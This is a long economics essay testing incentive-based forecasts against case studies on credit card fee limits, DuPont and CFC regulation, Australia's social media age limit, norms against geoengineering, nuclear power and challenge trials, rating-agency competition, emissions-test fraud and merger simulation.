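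A ProMarket essay marking the article's fiftieth anniversary lists five weaknesses in the article, the first of which is overclaiming. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes a milder version of the argument, which the economist Sam Peltzman defends. In this version, rules that protect the public can still favour large companies, which can more easily afford to prove that a drug works or to comply with the Dodd-Frank Act.

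The theory is also rather hard to refute. Stigler accepted that some rules plainly hurt the industries they cover, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he said the same theory could explain them. The theory is useful for prediction only if forecasters can use it to identify beforehand which industries will win.

### Credit card fees

The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act passed the Senate by 90 votes to 5 in May 2009, in the aftermath of the financial crisis, even though incentives seemed to favor the banks. A few large banks collected billions of dollars in credit card fees, while the typical customer had little to gain from fighting them. The act stopped banks from charging customers for exceeding their credit limit unless the customers had agreed to such fees in advance. It also restricted late fees and interest rate increases.

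Critics then made a different forecast from incentives. They predicted that banks would still want the money, so they would raise other charges or lend less, and regulators would have to keep chasing new charges. The American Bankers Association argued this in 2013. Even some supporters of limits on late fees, including the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, had worried in 2009 that lenders would adjust other rates and fees to compensate.

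*Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) tested the forecast with data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks. The law covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, although banks market the two in similar ways and check the same personal credit scores for both. Before the law, fees and interest charges on both kinds of card had moved together. Small-business cards could therefore serve as a guide to what would have happened to consumer cards without the law.

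The limits cut consumers' borrowing costs by 1.6% of their average balances a year, or $22.58 per account. Customers with credit scores below 660 saved $57.69. Total savings nationwide were $11.9 billion a year. The researchers found no offsetting increase in interest charges and no reduction in credit limits or borrowing. Their best estimate was that banks recovered about none of the lost fees, but the data could not rule out a recovery of up to 61%. Even at 61%, borrowers would have kept about $4.6 billion of the annual savings.

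A forecast that banks will fully recover lost fees makes sense if competition has already pushed the total price down to the bank's costs. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year, and the bank collects $80 in interest and $20 in fees. If it loses the fees, it has to charge $100 in interest or close the account. But suppose it was collecting $110 in interest and $30 in fees that customers hadn't noticed when they chose the card. Without the fees, it would still make a $10 profit. Customers who had ignored the fees also won't accept a higher interest rate in return for losing them, so raising the rate may drive away more business than the increase is worth. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that limits on fees can lower total costs only where competition is weak and customers overlook some of the charges.

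The forecast was more accurate for some borrowers than for others. Nelson (2025), in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, examined the law's restrictions on raising interest rates. Before the law, banks made such increases on about half of borrowing accounts each year, often because they had learned that a customer was riskier than expected. After the law, they charged safer and riskier customers more similar rates. Average prices and lenders' profits fell. But Nelson's model implies that more than 30% of the safest subprime borrowers faced a new price higher than they were willing to pay.

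Nelson still estimates that consumers as a group gained at every level of credit score. *Does the Card Act Affect Price Responsiveness?* found another drawback, which is that card companies became less likely to match their competitors' rate cuts after the law. Neither result supports the forecast that banks would recover everything, but both show that some consumers can lose even when consumers save on average.

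The law also required every monthly card statement to show how much the customer would save by repaying the debt within three years. This disclosure had little effect, even though it concerned the customer's own money. It raised the share of accounts paying at that rate by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%, and saved borrowers at most $57 million a year. The limits on fees saved them about 200 times as much.

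### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont was the world's largest producer, with about a quarter of global capacity. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat, but it also lobbied to delay regulation and warned of the cost to the economy.

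The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. European companies continued to make them, and *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. When the threat of further regulation receded in the early 1980s, the company stopped funding the work.

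In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's scientists reviewed the evidence the next year, and its managers came to think strict American rules were likely. In September 1986 the company announced that it would support an international limit on CFCs. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve production by the late 1990s. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont said it would phase out CFCs.

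DuPont's executives said they had followed the science, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that money mattered too. By the mid-1980s the main CFCs earned thin profits, while DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to face fewer competitors. But customers would pay those prices only if governments took the cheaper CFCs off the market. A DuPont manager later explained that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle", according to *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

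This partly fits Stigler's theory, since the treaty favoured a few large companies that could afford the research. But the rules then became stricter than DuPont wanted. Congress taxed the extra profits on scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes. Electronics companies also found ways to clean circuit boards with water or skip cleaning altogether, which took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

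Researchers disagree about whether the substitutes made the treaty possible or the treaty produced the substitutes. Dialogue Earth supports the view that the substitutes came first, noting that DuPont identified a leading one, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Sunstein (2011) also gives American companies much of the credit for the treaty's success because they led the development of substitutes.

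In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes for CFCs. Few appeared before governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and patents showed no upward trend. Patents on the substitutes then rose by about 400% relative to other industrial chemicals, though a different statistical method put the rise at 135%, so its size is uncertain. The rise was gradual and became statistically significant only in 1989. This suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions until the treaty was signed, which should have made patents jump at once and then fall back.

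Turning a known molecule into a product that could replace CFCs in millions of refrigerators still required a lot of work. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that in March 1988 DuPont and a competitor expected safety tests on their leading candidates to take at least five years. The treaty therefore seems to have caused much of the development work.

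It can't explain DuPont's change of position, though, because that came a year earlier. Falkner (2005) notes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont revived its research in 1986, before there was a treaty, and was spending more than $45 million a year on it by 1989. Most likely, the threat of regulation made substitutes worth developing, and the prospect of selling them then made regulation easier for DuPont to accept. Someone forecasting DuPont's behaviour in 1980 from its profits at the time would have expected it to resist indefinitely. They would have been wrong because they treated the payoff as fixed, when a credible threat of regulation could change it.

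### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the main social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The law doesn't punish children or parents, or forbid children to watch videos or read posts without an account.

The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 4,121 children and their parents just before the limit took effect, then surveyed about 1,000 of the families again in March and April 2026. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 who took part both times. The share who had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. The share with an account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%.

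The law covers only accounts, so they are a better test of compliance than the small fall in use that news reports emphasised. The result is still weak by that test. Half of the children who had kept an account said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had estimated their age wrongly. Some children evaded the rule, and 37% had listed their age as 16 or over. But few used technical tricks such as hiding their location, perhaps because they didn't need to.

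Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* reports that supporters of the limit, including Jonathan Haidt, cite platforms' removal of 4.7 million accounts. But a child could have had several of those accounts or opened a new one afterwards.

Some activity seems to have moved to other services. The share of children using Pinterest, which eSafety hadn't listed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Daily use of messaging services rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, according to Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*. The share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media also rose, from 23.3% to 33.3%.

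Three months was long enough to show that many platforms had not checked ages effectively, but too short to show much about children's mental health, particularly when most of those with accounts had kept them. The survey found little change in well-being or offline activities, but this isn't evidence of what would happen if the platforms complied. The study also has no comparison group, because the limit applied to the whole country at once. The children were a few months older at the second survey, and older children are more likely to have accounts, so the limit may have had a somewhat larger effect than the fall in account ownership suggests. On the other hand, some children may have been reluctant to admit in a government survey that they still had an account.

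In July eSafety said platforms had improved somewhat since March, but it remained concerned about five of them. Its investigations were still open. It planned further surveys at six months, one year and two years, and the later ones should give much better evidence of whether children spend their time differently.

### What makes a rule work

A regulator has to be able to tell whether a company is obeying the law. Card fees appear in bank records, and the data that Agarwal and colleagues used came from a banking regulator. CFCs had only a few large producers, and scientists can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Australia's regulator can find a 13-year-old with an account fairly easily, but to prove a breach it has to show in court that the platform failed to take reasonable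 steps. That means examining what the company could have done, how well it would have worked and how much it would have cost.

The expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, also has to exceed the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose underage accounts earn a platform $30 million a year and the fine for keeping them is $60 million. If the regulator has a one in five chance of winning a case each year, the expected fine is $12 million a year, so breaking the rule is profitable. Doubling the fine raises the expected fine to only $24 million. Keeping the original fine but tripling the regulator's chance of winning raises it to $36 million, which makes compliance cheaper.

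The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media* reported that Australia's government doubled the maximum penalties in June 2026, although eSafety's July statement described proposed new powers as still awaiting Parliament. Larger fines will do little unless the regulator can win cases. Similarly, the prospect of large damages in the lawsuits that follow the 2026 verdicts against Meta and Google will do little unless plaintiffs can win.

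Companies and customers may also be able to move the activity somewhere the rule doesn't apply. The American aerosol ban left European producers free to expand. To prevent this, the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join and threatened to ban products made with CFCs. Life insurers could get around their 2021 capital reform more easily, by turning to private ratings. Australian children can get around the social media age limit by using an app it doesn't cover, or by using a covered app without logging in.

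Even an effective rule may arrive after much of the harm. The dates below show how long each of the three took.

| Case | Early warning or attempt | Governments agreed the rule | Rule took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fees | 2008, when a similar bill passed the House but not the Senate | May 2009 | February and August 2010 |
| CFCs | 1974, Molina and Rowland's paper | September 1987 | 1989, with much stricter limits in the 1990s |
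| Under-16 accounts | 2017, Sean Parker's remark about children's brains | November 2024 | December 2025 |

Delaying a law does more damage if the harm continues after the practice stops. If the 2008 card bill had produced the same savings a year sooner, borrowers would have been about $12 billion better off, but the overcharging stopped once the limits took effect. CFCs remain in the air for decades, so those companies released between 1974 and 1987 kept destroying ozone long after the treaty. Preregistration also came too late for the older drugs that doctors still prescribe. A forecaster who expects a law to stop a harmful practice therefore needs to estimate when it will do so and how much permanent damage will have been done by then.

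### Verdicts

| Prediction | Payoff | Response | Effect | Counterforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industries acquire regulation and benefit from it | Held | Held | Partly held | Partly held |
| Banks recover lost card fees, so borrowers save nothing | Partly held | Partly held | Failed | Untested |
| CFC producers resist limits and the ozone layer suffers | Partly held | Partly held | Held | Partly held |
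| Platforms keep underage accounts despite Australia's limit, and children suffer | Untested | Partly held | Untested | Partly held |

The card forecast's premises about payoff and response partly held, since lenders did raise prices for some safer borrowers. For CFCs, both premises held until the mid-1980s, when DuPont began to expect more profit from substitutes. In Australia, platforms kept many underage accounts, but no study has shown how much they earn from those accounts or whether profit was the reason for the weak age checks.

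## When norms change the outcome

A norm is an expectation that members of a group share and enforce by disapproving of anyone who breaks it. It differs from a law, which the state enforces with fines or prison, and from a fear of losing customers, which is a concern about revenue. For example, a climate scientist is responding to a norm if they drop an experiment that is legal because colleagues would think less of anyone who ran it. The three often work together because widespread disapproval can lead to a law or a boycott. This can make it hard to tell how much effect a norm has by itself.

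### Three technologies that people held back

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for technologies that people had held back from despite large apparent gains. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, it draws lessons from its researcher Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

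One proposed form of geoengineering is to spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has tried it. Most climate scientists and many environmental groups oppose it, partly because they fear that governments would do less to cut emissions.

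Until 2006 a taboo against publishing on geoengineering kept output to one or two papers a year. Then Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland for work on the ozone layer, published an essay that took the idea seriously. By 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year. Opposition to outdoor experiments lasted longer. Universities cancelled planned tests in Britain and Sweden after protests, although researchers completed two small releases in Russia and Britain, according to DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026). The opposition partly sustains itself, because critics object that nobody has shown the technology to be safe, and showing that would require experiments.

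Opposition to nuclear power began with local protests, such as those that stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, and grew into national movements. American campaigners never won a national ban, but regulators kept adding safety rules. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023) reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. It estimates that nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal under different rules. At that difference, using nuclear power instead of coal for a fifth of American electricity (about 800 million megawatt-hours a year) would save $16 billion a year and prevent around 20,000 early deaths from air pollution. Nuclear power would save little money compared with natural gas, which has already replaced much of the coal.

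Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, when 94% of voters rejected new reactors. Germany decided to close its reactors that same year. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of them cost $3.4 billion a year and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year, while the reduced risk of accidents and the waste avoided were worth $0.2 billion. France had protests too, but it still gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. In the countries that rejected nuclear power, public disapproval worked mostly through laws and regulations.

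Challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, can test a vaccine faster because researchers don't have to wait for people to catch the disease. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* describes an estimate that they could have sped up the licensing of COVID-19 vaccines by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. The larger figure is eight times the smaller, so the range reflects only uncertainty about the time saved. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the money at stake at $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

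The objections came mainly from medical ethics. For decades, American researchers in the Tuskegee study withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The study became a scandal in 1972, and Congress responded in 1974 with a law that led to ethics boards reviewing research on people. Opponents of challenge trials still cite Tuskegee, although its researchers didn't infect anyone. Ethics boards also have good reason to be cautious, because people will blame them if a volunteer dies in a trial they approved, but hardly anyone will blame them for deaths from a delayed vaccine.

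British researchers first deliberately infected volunteers with COVID-19 about a year into the pandemic, after regulators had authorised several vaccines. Ethical concerns caused only part of the delay, since preparing the trial also took months. The norm against infecting volunteers is also much weaker than a ban. Challenge trials are standard for testing vaccines against diseases such as malaria and dengue, according to Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery*, and they helped to develop a malaria vaccine that the World Health Organization recommends.

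### Whether anyone could have captured the gain

If nobody had an incentive to begin with, these cases don't show that norms can defeat incentives. AI Impacts concedes that this possibility is the biggest reason to doubt its conclusion. Most of the gains would have gone to the public, and if no single actor could have captured enough of them, the payoff premise was false and no norm was needed to stop anyone.

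Suppose geoengineering costs $5 billion a year and benefits the world by $1 trillion. A country or company that pays for all of it breaks even only if it receives at least 0.5% of the benefit. AI Impacts estimates that a large country might gain about $10 billion a year, but an oil company would gain little, and a coastal city would do better to build levees. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) likewise reports that a Harvard researcher concluded rogue players are unlikely to take control of the climate.

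Even for large countries, most of the benefit is decades away, so the fact that none has started is weak evidence about norms. The cancelled experiments are better evidence because they were small and the scientists who proposed them wanted the results.

The payoff for vaccine makers is harder to judge. Trials cost them billions of dollars, so a faster method might have saved money, but demand would have lasted, and selling the vaccines a month or two earlier might not have raised total sales by much. Governments had a clearer reason to want speed, because they bore the economic cost of the pandemic and answered to the people at risk. The same is true of Germany's reactors. The three cases are therefore decent evidence that norms can restrain scientists and governments, but weak evidence that they can restrain a company that expects a large profit. The cases also can't show how often norms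 succeed, because the researchers searched only for examples of restraint, as AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* explains.

### A fine that made parents later

Money can also weaken a norm that was already working. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents who came more than ten minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels (about $2.70), and the monthly fee was about $380. Twelve weeks later the centres dropped the fine.

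| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

A simple incentive forecast would have got the direction of the change wrong. The fine gave parents a financial reason to be on time, yet twice as many came late, so the response premise failed. Ten centres is a small sample, but lateness rose more at every fined centre than at any of the others. If the fine had made no difference, random assignment would produce that pattern only 1 time in 210.

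The popular explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. The service was also cheap compared with a babysitter, who earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The parents' contract didn't mention lateness, so they may have worried that a centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expelling a child. They would then have concluded from the fine that nothing worse than a small charge would happen. Either explanation could explain why parents kept coming late after the fine ended.

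The day-care researchers accept that a very large fine would probably have reduced lateness. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, described a similar situation to people in an online survey. In the initial results, people expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and their moral view of lateness didn't change in the way the popular explanation implies. But they were predicting their own behaviour in an imaginary day-care centre, and most people would probably also have wrongly predicted that the fine would reduce lateness at the real one. The original result is therefore still good evidence that a small penalty can backfire, though not that it usually will. A regulator that sets a low fine for a company risks the same outcome, because managers who once thought of a practice as wrong may start to treat it as a business expense.

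### Bankers and coin tosses

Norms don't always favour honesty. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) asked employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results online. Each winning toss could earn them $20, and nobody could check. Beforehand, the researchers asked some of the employees about their jobs and the rest about unrelated matters, such as how much television they watched.

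Employees who had answered the unrelated questions reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, close to what honest people would report, while those reminded of their work reported 58.2%. Anyone who misreported a toss knew it, unlike the financial advisers who believed in their own bad advice. Both groups of employees could earn the same amount by lying, so the money can't explain the difference. Other professionals didn't become less honest when they thought about their jobs. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the bank's business culture encouraged dishonesty.

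In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) tried to repeat the experiment. They tested 148 employees of a bank in the Middle East and 620 of one in Asia, according to the news site Inverse, and found no significant dishonesty in either group after reminding them of their work.

The new result doesn't show that the old one was wrong. *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, says the researchers approached 27 institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. The original team replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably the least willing to let anyone test their staff. The bank in its own study was also involved in trading and investment. Together, the two studies suggest that norms vary from bank to bank, so a forecaster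 can't assume that everyone in an industry will respond to a temptation in the same way.

### What helps a norm to last

AI Impacts' cases suggest four conditions that help a norm to hold back a technology.

| Case | Small professional community | Clear line | Vivid disaster | Law behind the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Yes | Yes, releasing particles outdoors | No | Very little |
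| Nuclear power | No | Yes, building a reactor | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Yes |
| Challenge trials | Yes | Yes, infecting a volunteer | Tuskegee | Yes |

In a small profession, the people who disapprove also review each other's papers and grant applications, so their disapproval can damage a career. But a small group can change its mind quickly if a prestigious member dissents, as Crutzen did. A clear line matters because people can't enforce a norm if they can't see when someone has broken it. AI Impacts notes that governments do break norms in secret, and gives the Soviet biological weapons programme as the best example.

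Disasters make a danger easy to remember, but the reaction may depend little on the damage. Japan's government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima, yet the accident led Germany to abandon nuclear power. AI Impacts isn't sure how much such events change minds and how much they give existing opponents a better argument.

Law matters most when someone doesn't care what their profession thinks. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create gene-edited twins, despite a strong norm against it. Other scientists condemned him, but only a court could send him to prison, and it did. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports that a New York startup, Origin Genomics, now wants to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks. Even if the company persuades scientists, it will still have to get the law changed.

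### Private money and geoengineering

Private money has begun to weaken the norm against geoengineering, which had little legal backing. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) reports that no treaty covers geoengineering and that countries have adopted neither of the two resolutions proposed at the UN Environment Assembly.

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American startup, is developing reflective particles and hopes governments will pay it to spray them. In October 2025 it raised $60 million, the largest funding round ever for a company of this kind (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025, *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*). That brought its total to $75 million. In a 2023 investor presentation, it expected about $1.5 billion a year in revenue from full-scale deployment, which could begin as soon as 2035 (Hiar, 2026, *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*). The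 company says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking.

The expected revenue is only 0.15% of the lowest estimate of the worldwide benefit, but it is a lot of money for a startup. With government contracts and a patent, a company could profit from cooling the planet even if it received little of the benefit itself. AI Impacts had considered oil companies, which would have to pay for the spraying, but not a contractor that would be paid to do it. A startup is also less vulnerable to disapproval than a university scientist, because it depends more on investors than on colleagues.

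A smaller company, Make Sunsets, has ignored the norm more openly. In 2022 it began launching balloons filled with sulphur dioxide, which it funds by selling "cooling credits". It has released too little to affect the climate, but Mexico responded by banning such releases.

The norm still has some force. Stardust had planned a test in the stratosphere for April 2026, but SRM360's *Stardust* notes that the company now has no plans for outdoor tests. It had earlier tested equipment outdoors without telling the public, using ordinary materials such as the white smoke from air shows. Governments are unlikely to hire a company that scientists distrust, so in May 2026 Stardust published details of its particles in six papers, most of them with university researchers. Critics object that a company shouldn't set the safety standards for its own product.

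The norm is weakening partly because of money, but also because many scientists have lost hope that cutting emissions will be enough. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a meeting in October 2026 where more than 250 people discussed deliberate intervention in the climate, a subject most scientists had long avoided.

Several American startups planned to sell carbon credits from fertilising the ocean with iron so that plankton would absorb more carbon. In 2013, after strong opposition from environmental groups, governments agreed on a rule that would allow research but not commercial use, and DW describes this as the end of those plans. Few countries had ratified the rule a decade later, and doubts about whether the method works may also have put investors off, so the outcome can't be attributed to the rule alone. But the governments acted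 before any company had tens of millions of dollars to spend defending the idea.

### Verdicts

| Prediction | Payoff | Response | Effect | Counterforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone will use geoengineering because it is so cheap | Partly held | Partly held | Untested | Partly held |
| Countries will build reactors where these save money and lives | Partly held | Partly held | Held | Partly held |
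| Vaccine makers will use challenge trials to finish sooner | Untested | Untested | Untested | Failed |

The premise that companies and governments would respond to incentives partly held for geoengineering, since startups have entered the field but no country has begun spraying. The premise about nuclear power's effects held, since deaths from air pollution rose when Germany closed reactors. Nobody knows whether vaccine makers would have used challenge trials if medical ethics had allowed them.

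## When competition and reputation change the outcome

Competition might stop a company from mistreating its customers even when no law or norm does, because the customers can leave. Kohn relied on this when he told Rajan that financial institutions would lose business if they disguised their risks. But people also use competition to predict the opposite, that companies with high standards will lose business to companies with lower ones until they all lower their standards. Both forecasts are based on incentives, and each has been right in some industries.

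### What a reputation is worth

Suppose an honest company earns a profit of P every year. It could cheat once, perhaps by using cheaper parts, and make a one-time gain of G, but its customers would find out and never return. Let d be the weight the company puts on next year's money, so that if d is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. The future profits it would lose by cheating are worth

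P × (d + d² + d³ + …) = P × d / (1 − d)

and it stays honest if G is no larger than this. When d is 0.9, d / (1 − d) is 9. A profit of 5 a year is then worth 45, which protects against a gain of 30. If competition cuts the profit to 3, the future is worth only 27, and cheating pays.

Competition can therefore weaken a company's reason to be honest by lowering prices, the effect we usually want from it. But the formula assumes that customers can go elsewhere. A monopolist's customers can't, which is one reason Google could have made its search results worse without losing revenue. Customers need some competition to be able to leave, but a lot of it can remove the profits a company would fear losing if they left.

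Customers also have to notice the cheating. If they take four years longer to find out, the company keeps its profits for those years, and its loss from being caught falls from 45 to 45 × 0.9⁴, or about 29.5. That is slightly less than the gain of 30, so even the more profitable company would cheat. Many bonds run for ten years or more, so an agency that rates them too generously may not be found out for a long time.

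### A third rating agency

Moody's and S&P dominated credit ratings for decades, and many regulators thought more competition would make ratings better. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this using the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare how the older agencies' ratings changed across industries.

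Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch gained more market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points larger, about one company in five had a rating one notch higher. Accounting for differences between companies reduced this to about one in nine. The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high.

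Ratings probably got worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. Defaults don't seem to have been harder to predict there, since companies' accounts predicted them just as well as in other industries. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition reduced the future profits the older agencies expected to earn from a good reputation.

The result is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence on government bonds is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share.

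There is better evidence that detection matters. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James, 2019) compared S&P's ratings with those of Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors. When brokerage firms merged or closed, some companies lost stock analysts who covered them, for reasons unrelated to the companies. S&P then became more likely to rate those companies higher than Egan-Jones did, presumably because fewer people were left to contradict it. Investors weren't entirely fooled, since they charged higher interest on bonds that S&P rated more generously than Egan-Jones.

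### Emissions tests in New York

Drivers in New York State have to get their cars' emissions tested regularly, usually at a private garage. The state fixes the price, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can by illegally passing cars that should fail. It has a reason to do this because a satisfied driver may come back for repairs, and a driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return the next year.

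In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million of these tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. For each additional competitor within a fifth of a mile, a station passed about one more in every 100 cars that should have failed. The comparison accounts for each car's model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood.

Stations that tested only their owners' fleets, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and they didn't become more lenient when they had more neighbours. This suggests that the leniency elsewhere came from competition, not from nearby stations teaching each other how to repair cars or rig tests. The effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001, for which the rules made one common form of cheating easier. Competition made almost no difference for newer cars, so a small change in the test removed much of the temptation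 to cheat.

Stations in their first year responded to competitors about four times as strongly as established ones. The reputation formula may explain this, because 40% of new stations closed within a year. If a station values next year's money at 0.9 but has only a 60% chance of still being open, its d is 0.54, and the prospect of earning 5 a year outweighs a gain of at most about 6.

The effect of competition is clear but modest. Earlier studies, mostly of an older and more easily manipulated test, estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed were passing fraudulently. One more nearby garage accounts for little of that fraud. Cheating by manufacturers may follow a similar pattern. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked fiercer competition to more emissions cheating by carmakers.

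### Airline safety after 1978

When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, pilots' unions and other critics warned that airlines would compete on price and save money on maintenance and training. Competition seemed likely to reward low standards, because passengers can easily compare fares but can't inspect an engine.

Flying became much safer instead. The fatal accident rate of large American airlines had been falling before 1978 and kept falling afterward. The big passenger airlines and their regional partners went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person.

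This doesn't mean that deregulation made flying safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death worldwide was about 1 in 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, 1 in 750,000 over the next ten years, and 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Because the risk fell worldwide, and not only where governments had deregulated, better aircraft, warning systems and training probably explain much of the improvement. Safety might have improved even faster in the United States if fares had stayed regulated.

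The economist Nancy Rose studied 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, particularly among the smaller ones. The reputation formula predicts this, although bad management might also cause both the losses and the accidents. Barnett and Mary Higgins found in 1989 that the jet airlines founded after deregulation had a worse safety record than the established ones, but fatal crashes are so rare that one or two can change such a comparison.

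The critics' biggest mistake was probably underestimating safety regulation. Congress had removed the controls on fares and routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration still licensed pilots, approved aircraft and inspected maintenance. An airline would have had to break the law to undercut its competitors by skipping inspections. A crash also costs an airline money, but Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in 1988 that the average loss to shareholders was far smaller than the harm to society, so reputation alone would have been weak protection.

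Air safety figures also leave out deregulation's effect on road deaths. Lower fares led some people to fly instead of driving, which is much more dangerous per mile, so deregulation could have saved lives even if it had made flying slightly riskier.

### Forecasting prices after a merger

Merger simulations produce numerical forecasts, unlike most of the forecasting in other industries, and are the closest thing to a scored record of predictions from incentives. When two competitors want to merge, economists use these models to estimate how much prices will rise, and they can later check their estimates against actual prices.

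A simulation has three steps. The first uses past sales to estimate how many customers each product loses when its price rises, and where those customers go. The second works out each product's cost by assuming that every company was already charging its most profitable price. The third puts the two companies under one owner and recalculates prices until no company could gain by changing its own.

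A small example shows why the answer is usually a price rise. Suppose a company sells 1,000 packs of a product and makes $2 on each. If it raises the price by 10 cents, it loses 50 sales. It gains $95 from the remaining 950 but loses $100 on the 50, so it leaves the price alone. Now suppose it buys a competitor that also makes $2 a pack, and 20 of the 50 lost customers would switch to that competitor's product. The company gets $40 back, so the price rise earns it a net $35.

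Björnerstedt and Verboven (2013) report an unusually good test in *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, because they made their forecast for Sweden's competition authority before the merger. GlaxoSmithKline wanted to buy AstraZeneca Tika, and the two were the only companies selling the painkiller paracetamol over the counter in Sweden. Their preferred simulation predicted that paracetamol prices would rise by 34% if the merger didn't cut costs. The authority allowed the merger in April 2009, and paracetamol prices over the next two years were 42% higher than in the two years before.

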